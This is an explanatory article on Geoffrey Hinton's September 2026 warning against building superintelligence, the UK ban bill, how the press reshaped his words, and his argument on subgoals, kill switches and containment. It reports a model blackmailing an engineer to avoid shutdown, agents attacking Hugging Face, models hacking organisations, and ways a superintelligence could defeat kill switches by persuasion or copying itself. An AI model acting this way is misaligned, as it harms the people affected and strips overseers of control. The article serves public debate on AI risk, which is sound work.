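# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 call to ban superintelligence

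## What Hinton said in September 2026 and why he said it then

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks laid the foundation for modern artificial intelligence (AI). On 7 September 2026 two British newspapers published a two-sentence warning from him about superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Hinton said it would be "very foolish" to develop superintelligence now, while there is no scientific consensus on whether people can control it and develop it safely. He added that losing control of an AI more intelligent than humans could be catastrophic and even lead to human extinction. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP), introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Hinton's warning was repeated alongside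 news of the bill and came to be described as a demand that governments ban the technology.

Hinton's standing explains much of the attention. At the University of Toronto, he did pioneering research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. He also taught Ilya Sutskever at Toronto, who later became one of the most influential scientists at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hinton joined Google in 2013 and later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). He helped create the Boltzmann machine, an early network that learns which patterns are likely in its data, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Journalists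 call him one of the three "godfathers of AI".

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That May he told Reuters that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" (Fortune, 2023). Earlier in 2026 he warned a Geneva conference by video link that it remained unclear whether humanity could co-exist with superintelligent AI (AFP, in Digital Journal, 2026). He had therefore held the fear in his September statement for at least three years, but the occasion for stating it was new.

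### The terms

Writers define superintelligence differently. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a co-chair of Parliament's all-party group on AI described it as AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains, and as the explicit goal of the major AI companies (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The *Daily Mail*'s article on Hinton defined it as an AI system more powerful than any single person, company or nation. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a system could outthink everyone alive and still have very little power if its owners kept it on an isolated computer and never acted on its advice. Sobel's bill has a third definition, based on the damage a system could do to national security.

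No company has announced a superintelligence. Companies today sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. The law firm Pinsent Masons uses "frontier AI" in much the same way in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, to mean the capabilities of the very latest models under development.

Many frontier models can work as agents, meaning they act by themselves over many steps, using tools such as code and the web, rather than answering one question and waiting for the next as a plain chatbot does. The broadcaster Timandra Harkness described the worry about agents in UnHerd (2026): given a simple task, such a system appears to use its initiative to find a solution, without regard for law or morals. Harkness doubts that even a superintelligence could kill everyone, so a reader can accept this observation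 without sharing Hinton's fears.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported, Hinton described the goal as finding a way to make sure AI systems benefit people even when the systems are smarter than people. He added that this must happen in a world where bad actors want to build robot soldiers, and that it "seems very hard" to him.

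Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. It differs from poor alignment, because a developer who finds a model pursuing the wrong aim still has control if they can retrain it or switch it off. The danger Hinton described arises only when a system has aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer do anything about it. His first sentence is about the lack of agreement on whether anyone can prevent this, and his second is about the consequences of being wrong.

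### Where the words appeared

The fullest account is Shivali Best's *Daily Mail* article of 7 September, which a Russian state-run translation site republished that evening as ИноСМИ's *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026). Best presents the two sentences as a statement in support of the bill, which Sobel was to bring to Parliament the next day. The bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. On its website, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* puts the risk of extinction from AI on a par with that of nuclear war.

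Three Russian outlets took the remark from *The Times*: Life.ru in *«Утрата контроля — катастрофа»* (2026), the state broadcaster's news site Вести.Ru in *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*, and RT in *«Крёстный отец» ИИ предупредил о риске для людей при разработке сверхинтеллекта* (2026). RT's text names the source as "Time", but its link leads to *The Times*. All three describe the paper as quoting Hinton, and none mentions an interview.

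The evidence suggests that Hinton's remark came from a prepared statement rather than an interview. The difference matters a little, because in an interview he would have chosen his words in reply to a journalist's questions. The *Daily Mail* calls the remark a prepared statement, and the sentence about extinction is the same in the material from both newspapers. The *Mail* may have copied that sentence from *The Times*, but that would not mean the remark came from an interview.

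Hinton does not call for a ban anywhere in the *Mail* article, although according to its headline he urged the government to prohibit superintelligent systems. The closest the article comes to a political demand is a 2025 quotation in which Hinton said that people must stand up to those in the technology industry who argue that AI should not be regulated at all. That is an argument for regulation of some kind, and plenty of people who oppose a ban would agree with it.

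Still, the headline had some basis. Hinton put his name to a bill whose central purpose is the "effective prevention" of superintelligence within the United Kingdom, according to the copy of the draft that ControlAI published as its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. He had also signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter asking for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety. It is fair to report that Hinton supported a ban, but reporting that he demanded one on 7 September attributes to him something he did not say and omits the condition he attached.

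A stronger claim, that no company can build superintelligence safely, has also circulated alongside Hinton's name. The closest match comes from Sobel, who told Parliament on 8 September that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as Pinsent Masons reported. Hinton made the weaker claim that scientists have not reached a consensus, which would be true even if some laboratory had a sound method but had failed to persuade everyone else. Producing such a method would answer Sobel, but Hinton's condition would also require the wider scientific community to accept it.

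### From 7 to 11 September

At 11:47 GMT on Monday 7 September, the regulatory news service MLex reported that ControlAI had published the draft bill and that, according to Parliament's agenda, Sobel was due to present it on Tuesday. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) added that bills from individual members without government backing usually have little chance of becoming law, and that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. Hinton's statement was circulating by that afternoon and had reached Russian readers by 17:27 GMT.

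This largely explains the timing. If a bill's practical purpose is to draw attention to an issue, press coverage is a large part of what its sponsors can hope to win, and a warning from a Nobel laureate on the eve of its introduction helps them get it. The *Mail* ties Hinton's statement to the bill alone. Other news might have prompted him to speak, but he mentioned none of it in his two sentences. AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had recently disclosed cases of models acting unprompted and sometimes deceptively, and financial regulators had issued warnings about frontier AI.

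Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on Tuesday 8 September. That afternoon, in *Time* magazine, Perrigo (2026) discussed the bill alongside a planned American one in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* and linked both to growing fears of AI systems escaping human control.

On Wednesday 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation. He said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" and that people developing the technology think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. After that, people began to treat Hinton's statement and the resignation as a single story.

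By the morning of Thursday 10 September, Hinton had also told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented this as an echo of a comment the day before by one of Anthropic's senior alignment scientists. Hinton was accepting someone else's figure as reasonable, which is a looser commitment than offering his own, and his statement of 7 September had given no probability. Semafor also quoted Paul Christiano, a researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce it. The same day, Harkness wrote in UnHerd that attempts to prevent self-improving AI were futile.

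On Friday 11 September, *The Guardian* reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that it was exploring future interventions but that the bill was not the right approach, according to the summary in BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*.

### How the condition dropped out

On 7 September, four Russian outlets, all state-run or state-funded, published versions of the same statement within about an hour and a quarter, but only two kept Hinton's condition.

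| Outlet | Time (Moscow) | Newspaper credited | Lack of scientific consensus | Sobel's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life.ru | 20:27 | *The Times* | Omitted | Omitted |
| RT | 21:12 | *The Times* | Omitted | Omitted |
| Вести.Ru | 21:25 | *The Times* | Included | Included |
| ИноСМИ | 21:44 | *Daily Mail* | Included | Included |

RT and Life.ru carried only the sentence about extinction. Hinton was giving a reason to hold back from one specific project until a certain condition is met, but without the preceding sentence he appears to be making a prediction about AI. RT's opening line broadened the claim further by attributing the danger to losing control of AI, without mentioning that Hinton was speaking of AI more intelligent than humans. That qualification appears only in the quotation later in RT's article.

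Вести.Ru did better, reporting that the bill's prospects looked slim because the government had not supported it. But its paraphrase changed the condition. The *Mail* described a missing consensus on whether people can control superintelligence and develop it safely, which Вести.Ru turned into one on the controlled and safe *use* of artificial intelligence, a broader category that includes every chatbot and photo filter. ИноСМИ translated the whole article, so it kept both sentences intact and also repeated the *Mail*'s headline about urging the government to impose a ban.

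The count of supporters shifted in a similar way. ControlAI told the *Mail* that more than 135 parliamentarians had backed its campaign, and Вести.Ru reported this as more than 130 who support the bill. But in an article written before the bill, Sobel described the coalition as over 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a security threat and support "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". A member could hold those views and still vote against a prohibition. The letter to Burnham is a better measure of support for the bill, and it had a little over half as many names.

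British and international outlets then described the letter in different ways. International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026), published on 12 September, described the request as one for a "kill switch" in the headline and "international safeguards" in the summary, and connected it with the warning from Anthropic. Three days later, Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, described it as a call for a ban and reported the government's refusal. A kill switch would stop a system that already exists, whereas Hinton's sentence was about whether to build such a system.

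## Hinton's argument against building superintelligence now

Hinton's two sentences of 7 September give a conclusion and one reason for it. The rest of his argument is spread across interviews from 2023 to late 2026. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
2. Give an AI agent a goal and it will form subgoals, aims it adopts because they help it reach that goal. Gaining control and avoiding shutdown will be among them.
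3. A system much more intelligent than people can defeat their attempts to restrain it.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system want to protect people.
5. People who lose control to such a system cannot get it back.
6. So nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it and develop it safely.

The argument also assumes that people should not run a real risk of permanent disaster when they could wait, though Hinton seldom says so explicitly.

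### Why he expects AI to overtake people

In early 2023, while trying to make AI use less energy, Hinton realised that digital computers running neural networks might be better than brains, according to RNZ's *Artificial intelligence found to be 'superior to biological intelligence'* (2024). His main reason is that copies of a digital model can pool what they learn. If 10,000 copies of one network each study a different part of the internet, every copy can soon know what all of them learned, whereas people must teach one another slowly.

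The copies pool what they learn by sharing gradients. During training, each copy calculates how to adjust its connection strengths to do better on the data it has just seen, and this set of adjustments is its gradient. Because the copies are identical, a given connection does the same job in all of them, so a computer can average the adjustments and apply the result to every copy. Brains differ too much from one another to share learning this way. In a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, published as dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton estimated that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits of information, whereas models with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits. On those figures, one exchange between copies carries as much information as at least ten billion sentences.

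This is a good reason to expect AI to know more than people, but a weaker reason to expect it to be more intelligent. Hinton told RNZ that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, knew thousands of times more than any one person, yet GPT-4 was not superintelligent. At a New York conference in May 2026, he suggested how AI could become more intelligent as well (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). In mathematics, an AI can invent conjectures, test them and learn from its failures without new human data. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar by reasoning from what they already believe. If a model reaches a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, it has found a mistake to learn from. This works best where a proof can show which belief is wrong, because elsewhere a model could make its beliefs consistent and still be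 mistaken.

Yann LeCun, another of the "godfathers", told Thompson the day before Thompson's 2025 conversation with Hinton that such systems could not become very powerful, because they were trained mostly on text, had no model of the world and could not plan. Hinton answered that AI was improving on all those fronts. Events since then favour Hinton, at least on planning. Ma (2026) recounted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents mounted a coordinated attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

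### From subgoals to control

Hinton next argues that a useful agent must break its task into subgoals, because nobody can direct its every move. Someone travelling to another continent, for example, must first get to an airport. He observes that some subgoals help with almost any task. These include gaining control, which lets an agent get more done, and staying switched on, without which it can do nothing. He told Thompson that developers would not have to build in an instinct for survival, because the system would work out for itself that it had to survive.

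Hinton's best-known example is about climate change, and he has changed it over time. In 2024 he told RNZ that an AI told to get rid of climate change might decide that the best way was to get rid of people. On 24 September 2026 he compared two agents in comments to *The Atlantic*, as Ma reported. He said that a moderately intelligent agent asked to reduce carbon dioxide would remove people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

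The change matters because the older version was about misunderstanding, and a more intelligent system should misunderstand less. Taken alone, the new version gives more reason to fear a mediocre agent with a lot of power than a superintelligence. Hinton's case against superintelligence therefore has to rest on the claim that a system can know exactly what people meant and still take control, because that is the quickest way to get the job done. At present, he said, these systems put achieving whatever goal people give them ahead of human well-being.

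Forming subgoals does not by itself imply seeking power. Hinton told Thompson that more power would help an agent "other things being equal", but often they are not equal. A traveller who needs a flight buys a ticket because it is cheaper than buying the airline, even though owning the airline would make the journey more certain. Seeking power also takes effort and may alarm people who can still switch the agent off, so an agent with a small, well-defined task may never find it worthwhile.

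The inference that an AI would seek control is stronger when its goal is open-ended, such as removing as much carbon dioxide as possible, because more control always helps. It is also stronger when the system is capable enough to take control with little effort. Hinton can therefore reasonably say that a superintelligence with an ambitious goal would have a reason to seek control, and would act on that reason unless something else in its aims outweighed it. This claim is weaker than saying that every agent will seek power, but it is enough to support an argument about risk.

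As evidence, Hinton cites a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He gave Thompson two explanations, that the model had picked up blackmail from text on the internet and that it had goals it could not achieve once it was off. If the model was imitating that text, developers could reduce the behaviour by choosing better training text, and more intelligent models would not necessarily behave worse. If it worked out the tactic from its goals, better text would not remove the motive, and better reasoning would make such tactics easier to find. One episode is not enough to show which explanation is right. But it is evidence against LeCun's view, as Thompson relayed it, that people would have to design bad intentions into a system, since Hinton says nobody trained the model to blackmail anyone.

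### The kill switch

In mid-September 2026, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act through the US Senate. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a "kill switch". Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

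That week Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The same article says that a bill would let the government use the switch, and places the Senate clash on a Tuesday. Both details are probably wrong, since Senator Kennedy said that the companies would be responsible for using the switch, and The Express Tribune dates Rand Paul's objection to Wednesday 16 September. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reported it that evening as Congress's latest failure to advance AI legislation. A separate House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE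 BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

The News International gives none of Hinton's reasons for the remark, but his earlier interviews suggest some. One is that somebody has to decide to use the switch, and a system that has read Machiavelli and every novel ever written would be very good at changing that person's mind. Even if AI systems cannot pull levers themselves, Hinton said in 2023, "they can certainly get us to pull levers" (Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He has also imagined systems that write code to change how they learn, according to Fortune (2024), so the system may have changed since people designed the switch for it.

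Another reason is that a model can be copied. Hinton calls digital intelligences immortal because, if one computer fails, the model can be restored on another that can run the same instructions. An off switch therefore stops only the copies it is connected to.

These reasons apply "in the long run". A kill switch may still be useful for today's models, which people can still often outwit, and Hinton did not call it useless. The Senate bill has a more immediate gap. As Senator Kennedy described it, the duty applies to companies that sell a model, so it might not cover a superintelligence that a company had built but was still testing in-house.

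Hinton's favourite comparison for AI is a tiger cub. In April 2025 he told CBS that people who have a really cute one should worry unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). The owner can manage the cub because the owner is stronger. That advantage will disappear, so the cub's good behaviour today is poor evidence of how the adult will behave. But the comparison also suggests that AI will have a predator's drives, which Hinton has not shown. Tigers inherit those drives, whereas he says that AI lacks the inborn motives people have. The comparison therefore cannot replace the argument about subgoals, and Hinton offered it only as the best way to understand the danger "emotionally".

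Developers could still deny a superintelligence any power by isolating it, but hardly anyone would pay to build one on those terms.

### Building AI that cares about people

If people cannot hold a superintelligence back, their safety depends on its goals. In August 2025 Hinton said technology companies should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to care for people and protect them. He returned to the idea in New York in May 2026, saying that everyone was pursuing more intelligence and hardly anyone was trying to make AI systems that care about people, although doing so was still possible.

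Hinton expects competition between companies to produce systems that are no kinder than people, whom evolution made loyal to their own group and nasty to others because rival bands fought for survival. In his advice on training data, he said that nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Two months earlier, he had complained that companies and researchers were not giving much thought to where AI will end up (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). In 2024 he mentioned Anthropic's attempts to teach chatbots moral principles as one way of making them safer, but he thinks there is still no method that anyone has good reason to trust with a superintelligence.

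Hinton also told Thompson that he wanted international research institutes to work out how to make the most powerful AI systems benevolent, so that these systems could control malevolent ones trained by bad actors. He said people would be unable to control the malevolent systems on their own.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise that these systems are beings. Replying to Hinton's New York talk, he wrote that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Lichtenberg, who quotes the reply, suggests that much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus were right. That seems mistaken, because a program with no inner life can still deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer.

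Marcus's objection is more serious for the remedy. If a model only imitates the language of people who care, its kind words are weak evidence of how it will act in situations unlike its training. A mother's care is valuable because it usually holds when it requires sacrifice and nobody is watching. Developers would need to show that an AI system's care also holds under those conditions, which they cannot do by talking to it.

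The idea is also hard to reconcile with Hinton's statement of 7 September, which asks for scientific consensus on whether people can control superintelligence as well as develop it safely. Mothers make decisions for their babies, so a caring superintelligence might keep people safe without leaving them in control. Hinton told RNZ that AI systems officially employed as assistants might really be in charge of everything, and in September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its task required it. Taken literally, his condition that people can control superintelligence would rule out the outcome he hopes for.

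### How likely, and how likely it needs to be

Hinton is often quoted as putting the danger at 10 to 20%, but the figure has covered different events.

| Date | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (Nolan) | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | None given |
| July 2025 (dig.watch) | About 20% | AI destroys everyone | 20 years |
| June 2026 (Lichtenberg) | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
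| September 2026 (BBC interview) | 10% | Human extinction | None given |

Hinton gives much the same range for an AI takeover as for human extinction, although a takeover need not kill everyone and so would normally be given the higher figure. He may think that a takeover would nearly always end in extinction, but more likely his numbers are too rough to separate the two. In April 2025 he called his estimate a "wild guess", and in July he told Thompson that such numbers were "gut feelings" and that nobody had a really good way to estimate them. In a November 2026 interview with Channel 4 News's Siobhan Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he spoke only of a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity.

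Hinton's argument would hold even if the chance of a takeover were much lower than 10%. In the CBS interview, he said the chance was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told Wiblin in an interview that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable.

Even a small chance of disaster can justify waiting. Waiting is better when the loss from the disaster, multiplied by the amount that waiting lowers its probability, is greater than the harm waiting causes, which includes medical treatments arriving late. If the disaster would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average.

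Waiting could also do great harm. A very generous assumption is that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so on that assumption, removing a 1% risk of extinction would justify a delay of about 16 months, and removing a 10% risk would justify about 13 years. The justified delay would be far longer if superintelligence prevented fewer deaths, or if we also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

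Engineers often learn by building something, watching it fail and fixing it, but they couldn't fix a superintelligence that had permanently escaped their control. If people wait and superintelligence turns out to have been safe all along, they will have lost only time, because they can still build it later.

Hinton has given less support to this premise than to the others. Unlike extinction, a loss of control that leaves people alive might not be permanent. Two of his remarks give reasons to think it would be. He has said that digital copies make an AI immortal, so destroying one machine would not destroy the system. He has also said that a superintelligence could outsmart people, so it could anticipate their attempts to regain control. Neither reason applies fully to the AI systems of 2026, which can cause serious trouble but cannot keep control permanently.

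### What would count as consensus

Hinton's September statement does not define scientific consensus. If it means unanimity, one dissenting researcher could block superintelligence forever. A bare majority would allow development to go ahead even if nearly half of the experts expected a disaster, which seems reckless when the loss would be permanent. It also matters whose opinions count, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

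Hinton told *The Atlantic* that American lawmakers had responded well to a comparison between regulating AI and the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks that medicines are safe. The FDA examines evidence from trials rather than polling every doctor, and Hinton similarly wants independent evaluators to test AI models.

A drug trial exposes a limited number of people, and doctors can stop it. But if Hinton is right that a superintelligence could defeat restraints, a failed trial of one could endanger everybody. Evidence of safety would have to come from weaker systems, and scientists would need to agree on a convincing reason to think the results would still hold for a much more intelligent one, not just agree that today's models are safe.

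### A ban or only caution

"Very foolish" is a judgement about what developers should do. To support a ban, one must also believe that a law could stop people from building superintelligence and that a milder rule would not work as well. In 2023 Hinton said that halting AI development might be rational but that expecting it to happen was naive, given the competition between companies and between countries. In One Decision's *the ai threat no one knows how to stop*, he saw no chance of stopping AI development and said the only hope was to work out how to make a benevolent superintelligence.

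Those remarks do not strictly contradict support for a ban on superintelligence, because governments could forbid one kind of system and allow the rest. But competitive pressure applies to superintelligence at least as much as to ordinary AI. In the *Atlantic* interview, Hinton compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and said the purpose of regulation was not to stop people developing things. That is easier to reconcile with testing and licensing than with a prohibition, although steering development could also include avoiding one kind of system.

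Competition also weakens the case for relying on individual companies to be cautious. If one company holds back and its rivals carry on, the danger hardly falls, so *r* is close to zero. Kennedy describes Anthropic's argument for carrying on in case China gets there first. Hinton told her that he was not convinced by it, and he favours slowing down. Because one company's restraint does so little, his argument is stronger as a case for a rule that binds every developer than as advice to any one of them. His reason for thinking that governments might accept such a rule is that everyone loses if AI takes over, so even rivals have an interest in preventing it.

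Hinton's premises best support a ban that ends once stated conditions are met. Each year of waiting has a downside, and nothing in the argument justifies continuing to wait after the danger has passed. The argument also depends on the ban working, because a ban that stopped only the more careful developers could let less careful ones build superintelligence first, and might raise the risk it was meant to lower.

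## What Hinton asked for before and after September 2026

For more than two years after leaving Google, Hinton warned about superintelligence without asking governments to ban it. He doubted anyone could slow AI down, and he wanted far more work on making it benevolent. He signed a call for a ban in October 2025 and supported a general slowdown in mid-September 2026. Three weeks later, he said that AI would not stop and that regulators should approve AI products the way they approve medicines.

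### 2023 and 2024: research before restraint

In March 2023, more than 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to developing advanced AI (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). Hinton did not sign it.

In early 2024, he explained the missing signature at a Toronto event run by the Vector Institute, an AI research organisation that he advises. He agreed that AI was moving too fast, but said "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down", according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He gave two reasons. The first was that there was too much money in going fast. He said profits had won even at OpenAI, where the situation had entirely favoured safety. He was probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman,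 and had to take him back within days. The second was that slowing down was "not the main point", which was to work out how to make AI systems benevolent so that they would not take over. He wanted "huge effort" put into that.

In 2024, Hinton thought the most important regulation was a ban on releasing the weights of big models, the parameters anyone would need to run them. Bad actors can retrain a model whose weights are public for harmful purposes, and he compared releasing one to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. So even then he did not object to prohibitions in principle. But this ban was aimed at people misusing AI, which he treated as a separate and more urgent problem than AI taking control.

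Later that year he began to endorse broader measures. In May he co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science*, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). In September, according to Fortune (2024), he joined Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others in a letter calling for each country to have an authority that responds to AI incidents, and for developers to promise not to cross certain red lines. In the long term they wanted an international body to make sure that states adopted minimum safety measures, including registering models and setting "tripwires", warning thresholds that call for action when a model crosses them.

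According to Fortune, this body would be meant to prevent the development of AI models that endanger the world. A year before he signed anything about superintelligence, Hinton had therefore accepted that governments might have to stop some systems from being built.

### From red lines to a prohibition

In September 2025 Hinton was one of more than 200 public figures and scientists who called for an international agreement on things AI should never do, such as impersonate a human or copy itself, as The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reported. The signatories wanted rules against dangerous uses of AI and dangerous behaviour by AI systems. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they did not say exactly how to reach the agreement, but suggested that scientists could publish verifiable standards and that countries could eventually negotiate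 a binding treaty.

A month later Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until certain conditions are met. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* described it as "yet another open letter", but the previous letter called for red lines on what a system may do, whereas the Statement would forbid anyone from building the system. Anyone who accepts Hinton's argument that a superintelligence could defeat attempts to restrain it has a reason to prefer a ban on building it, because a rule about its behaviour is worthless once nobody can enforce it.

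Hinton's statement of 7 September 2026 repeated the condition about scientific consensus. Five days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. He added that nobody knows whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them until somebody solves that problem (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

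This was a change from 2024, when Hinton had called slowing down beside the point. Wood reports no explanation for it. One plausible reason is that Hinton's old objection had weakened. He had argued that companies would not give up the profits from going fast, and now the head of a leading company was publicly proposing that they slow down.

### The Senate briefing

On 16 September Hinton attended a private meeting at the US Capitol. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had arranged it to brief senators of both parties on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (first reported by Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had recently announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The other two speakers on the programme were Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face,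 and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2025 Statement (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

As he left, Hinton said there was "a year maybe" to set limits, HuffPost Greece reported. In India, Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026) summarised the remark differently, as a warning that AI could bypass human control within a year. Hinton was giving lawmakers a deadline, not predicting when disaster would strike. Governments need time to pass a law, hire inspectors and develop tests, so they may have to start well before the danger arrives.

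### Approval on the model of medicines

Hinton talked about the briefing on 6 October in an episode of the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, hosted by Nayeema Raza. The fullest written account is in Chinese, 虎嗅网's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间* (2026). Hinton said the meeting had made him slightly more optimistic, although the senators who came were already worried about AI and did not represent Congress as a whole. He most liked the idea, raised at the meeting, that AI companies should have to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug companies do.

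This kind of rule, called pre-release approval, would require a developer to gather evidence about a new frontier model, submit it to independent evaluators and persuade a regulator that the risk was acceptable. Companies now usually release a model first and deal with problems as they appear. Hinton wants the burden of proof about a model's safety to fall on its developer instead of the public.

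Raza asked Hinton about the two extremes in the debate, racing ahead and stopping completely, and Hinton said the choice was unrealistic. He said AI was already too useful in science, medicine and education, and too profitable, for everyone to give it up. Some companies and countries might wait, but others would not. He wanted governments to use regulation, taxes and incentives to make socially useful products the profitable ones. He gave Amodei's plan an A, and gave Amodei an A+ for the courage to propose it in public. He also rejected the idea that AI should regulate AI, because he thought people should decide which risks society accepts, even if AI systems help with testing and monitoring.

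Hinton thought that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare. He was concerned that AI was increasingly helping to develop the next generation of AI. On 28 September he had put his name to a paper on this subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, together with Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. They described a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. They called the evidence preliminary and said that limits on computing power, data or training time could hold the loop back. If the loop did take hold, a regulator's safety tests could be out of date before it had finished writing them.

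A week after the podcast, Hinton told *The Guardian* that people had "a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In the same interview, he answered criticism from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Within a month, he had said that lawmakers had about a year to set limits, regulators had one or two years to prepare, and everybody had a couple of years to adapt. The figures don't contradict one another, because the tasks differ, but they are too rough to plan around.

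Pre-release approval has a gap that Hinton came close to identifying. Raza asked whether a model that a company had judged too dangerous to release could get out by itself. Hinton replied that a stored model is only a file and can do nothing, and that the risk begins when the company runs it to test it. If so, a company could lose control of a model before applying for approval. American law deals with a similar problem in drug regulation by requiring a company to apply to the FDA before it tries a new drug on people. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover what companies do with their models in-house.

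### The scientists' letter on containment

On 13 October Hinton signed a letter about precisely that stage, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). It has 420 signatories, from 34 countries according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They include the co-leaders of the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, as The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) noted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, and the scientists expected future incidents to be "far more damaging". They made three recommendations:

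1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of hacking should immediately adopt containment systems that give a high level of assurance. They should start by airgapping these models, which means disconnecting them from the internet.
2. An international body should standardise best practices for alignment, and for methods of containment that allow a model more access than airgapping does. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
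3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

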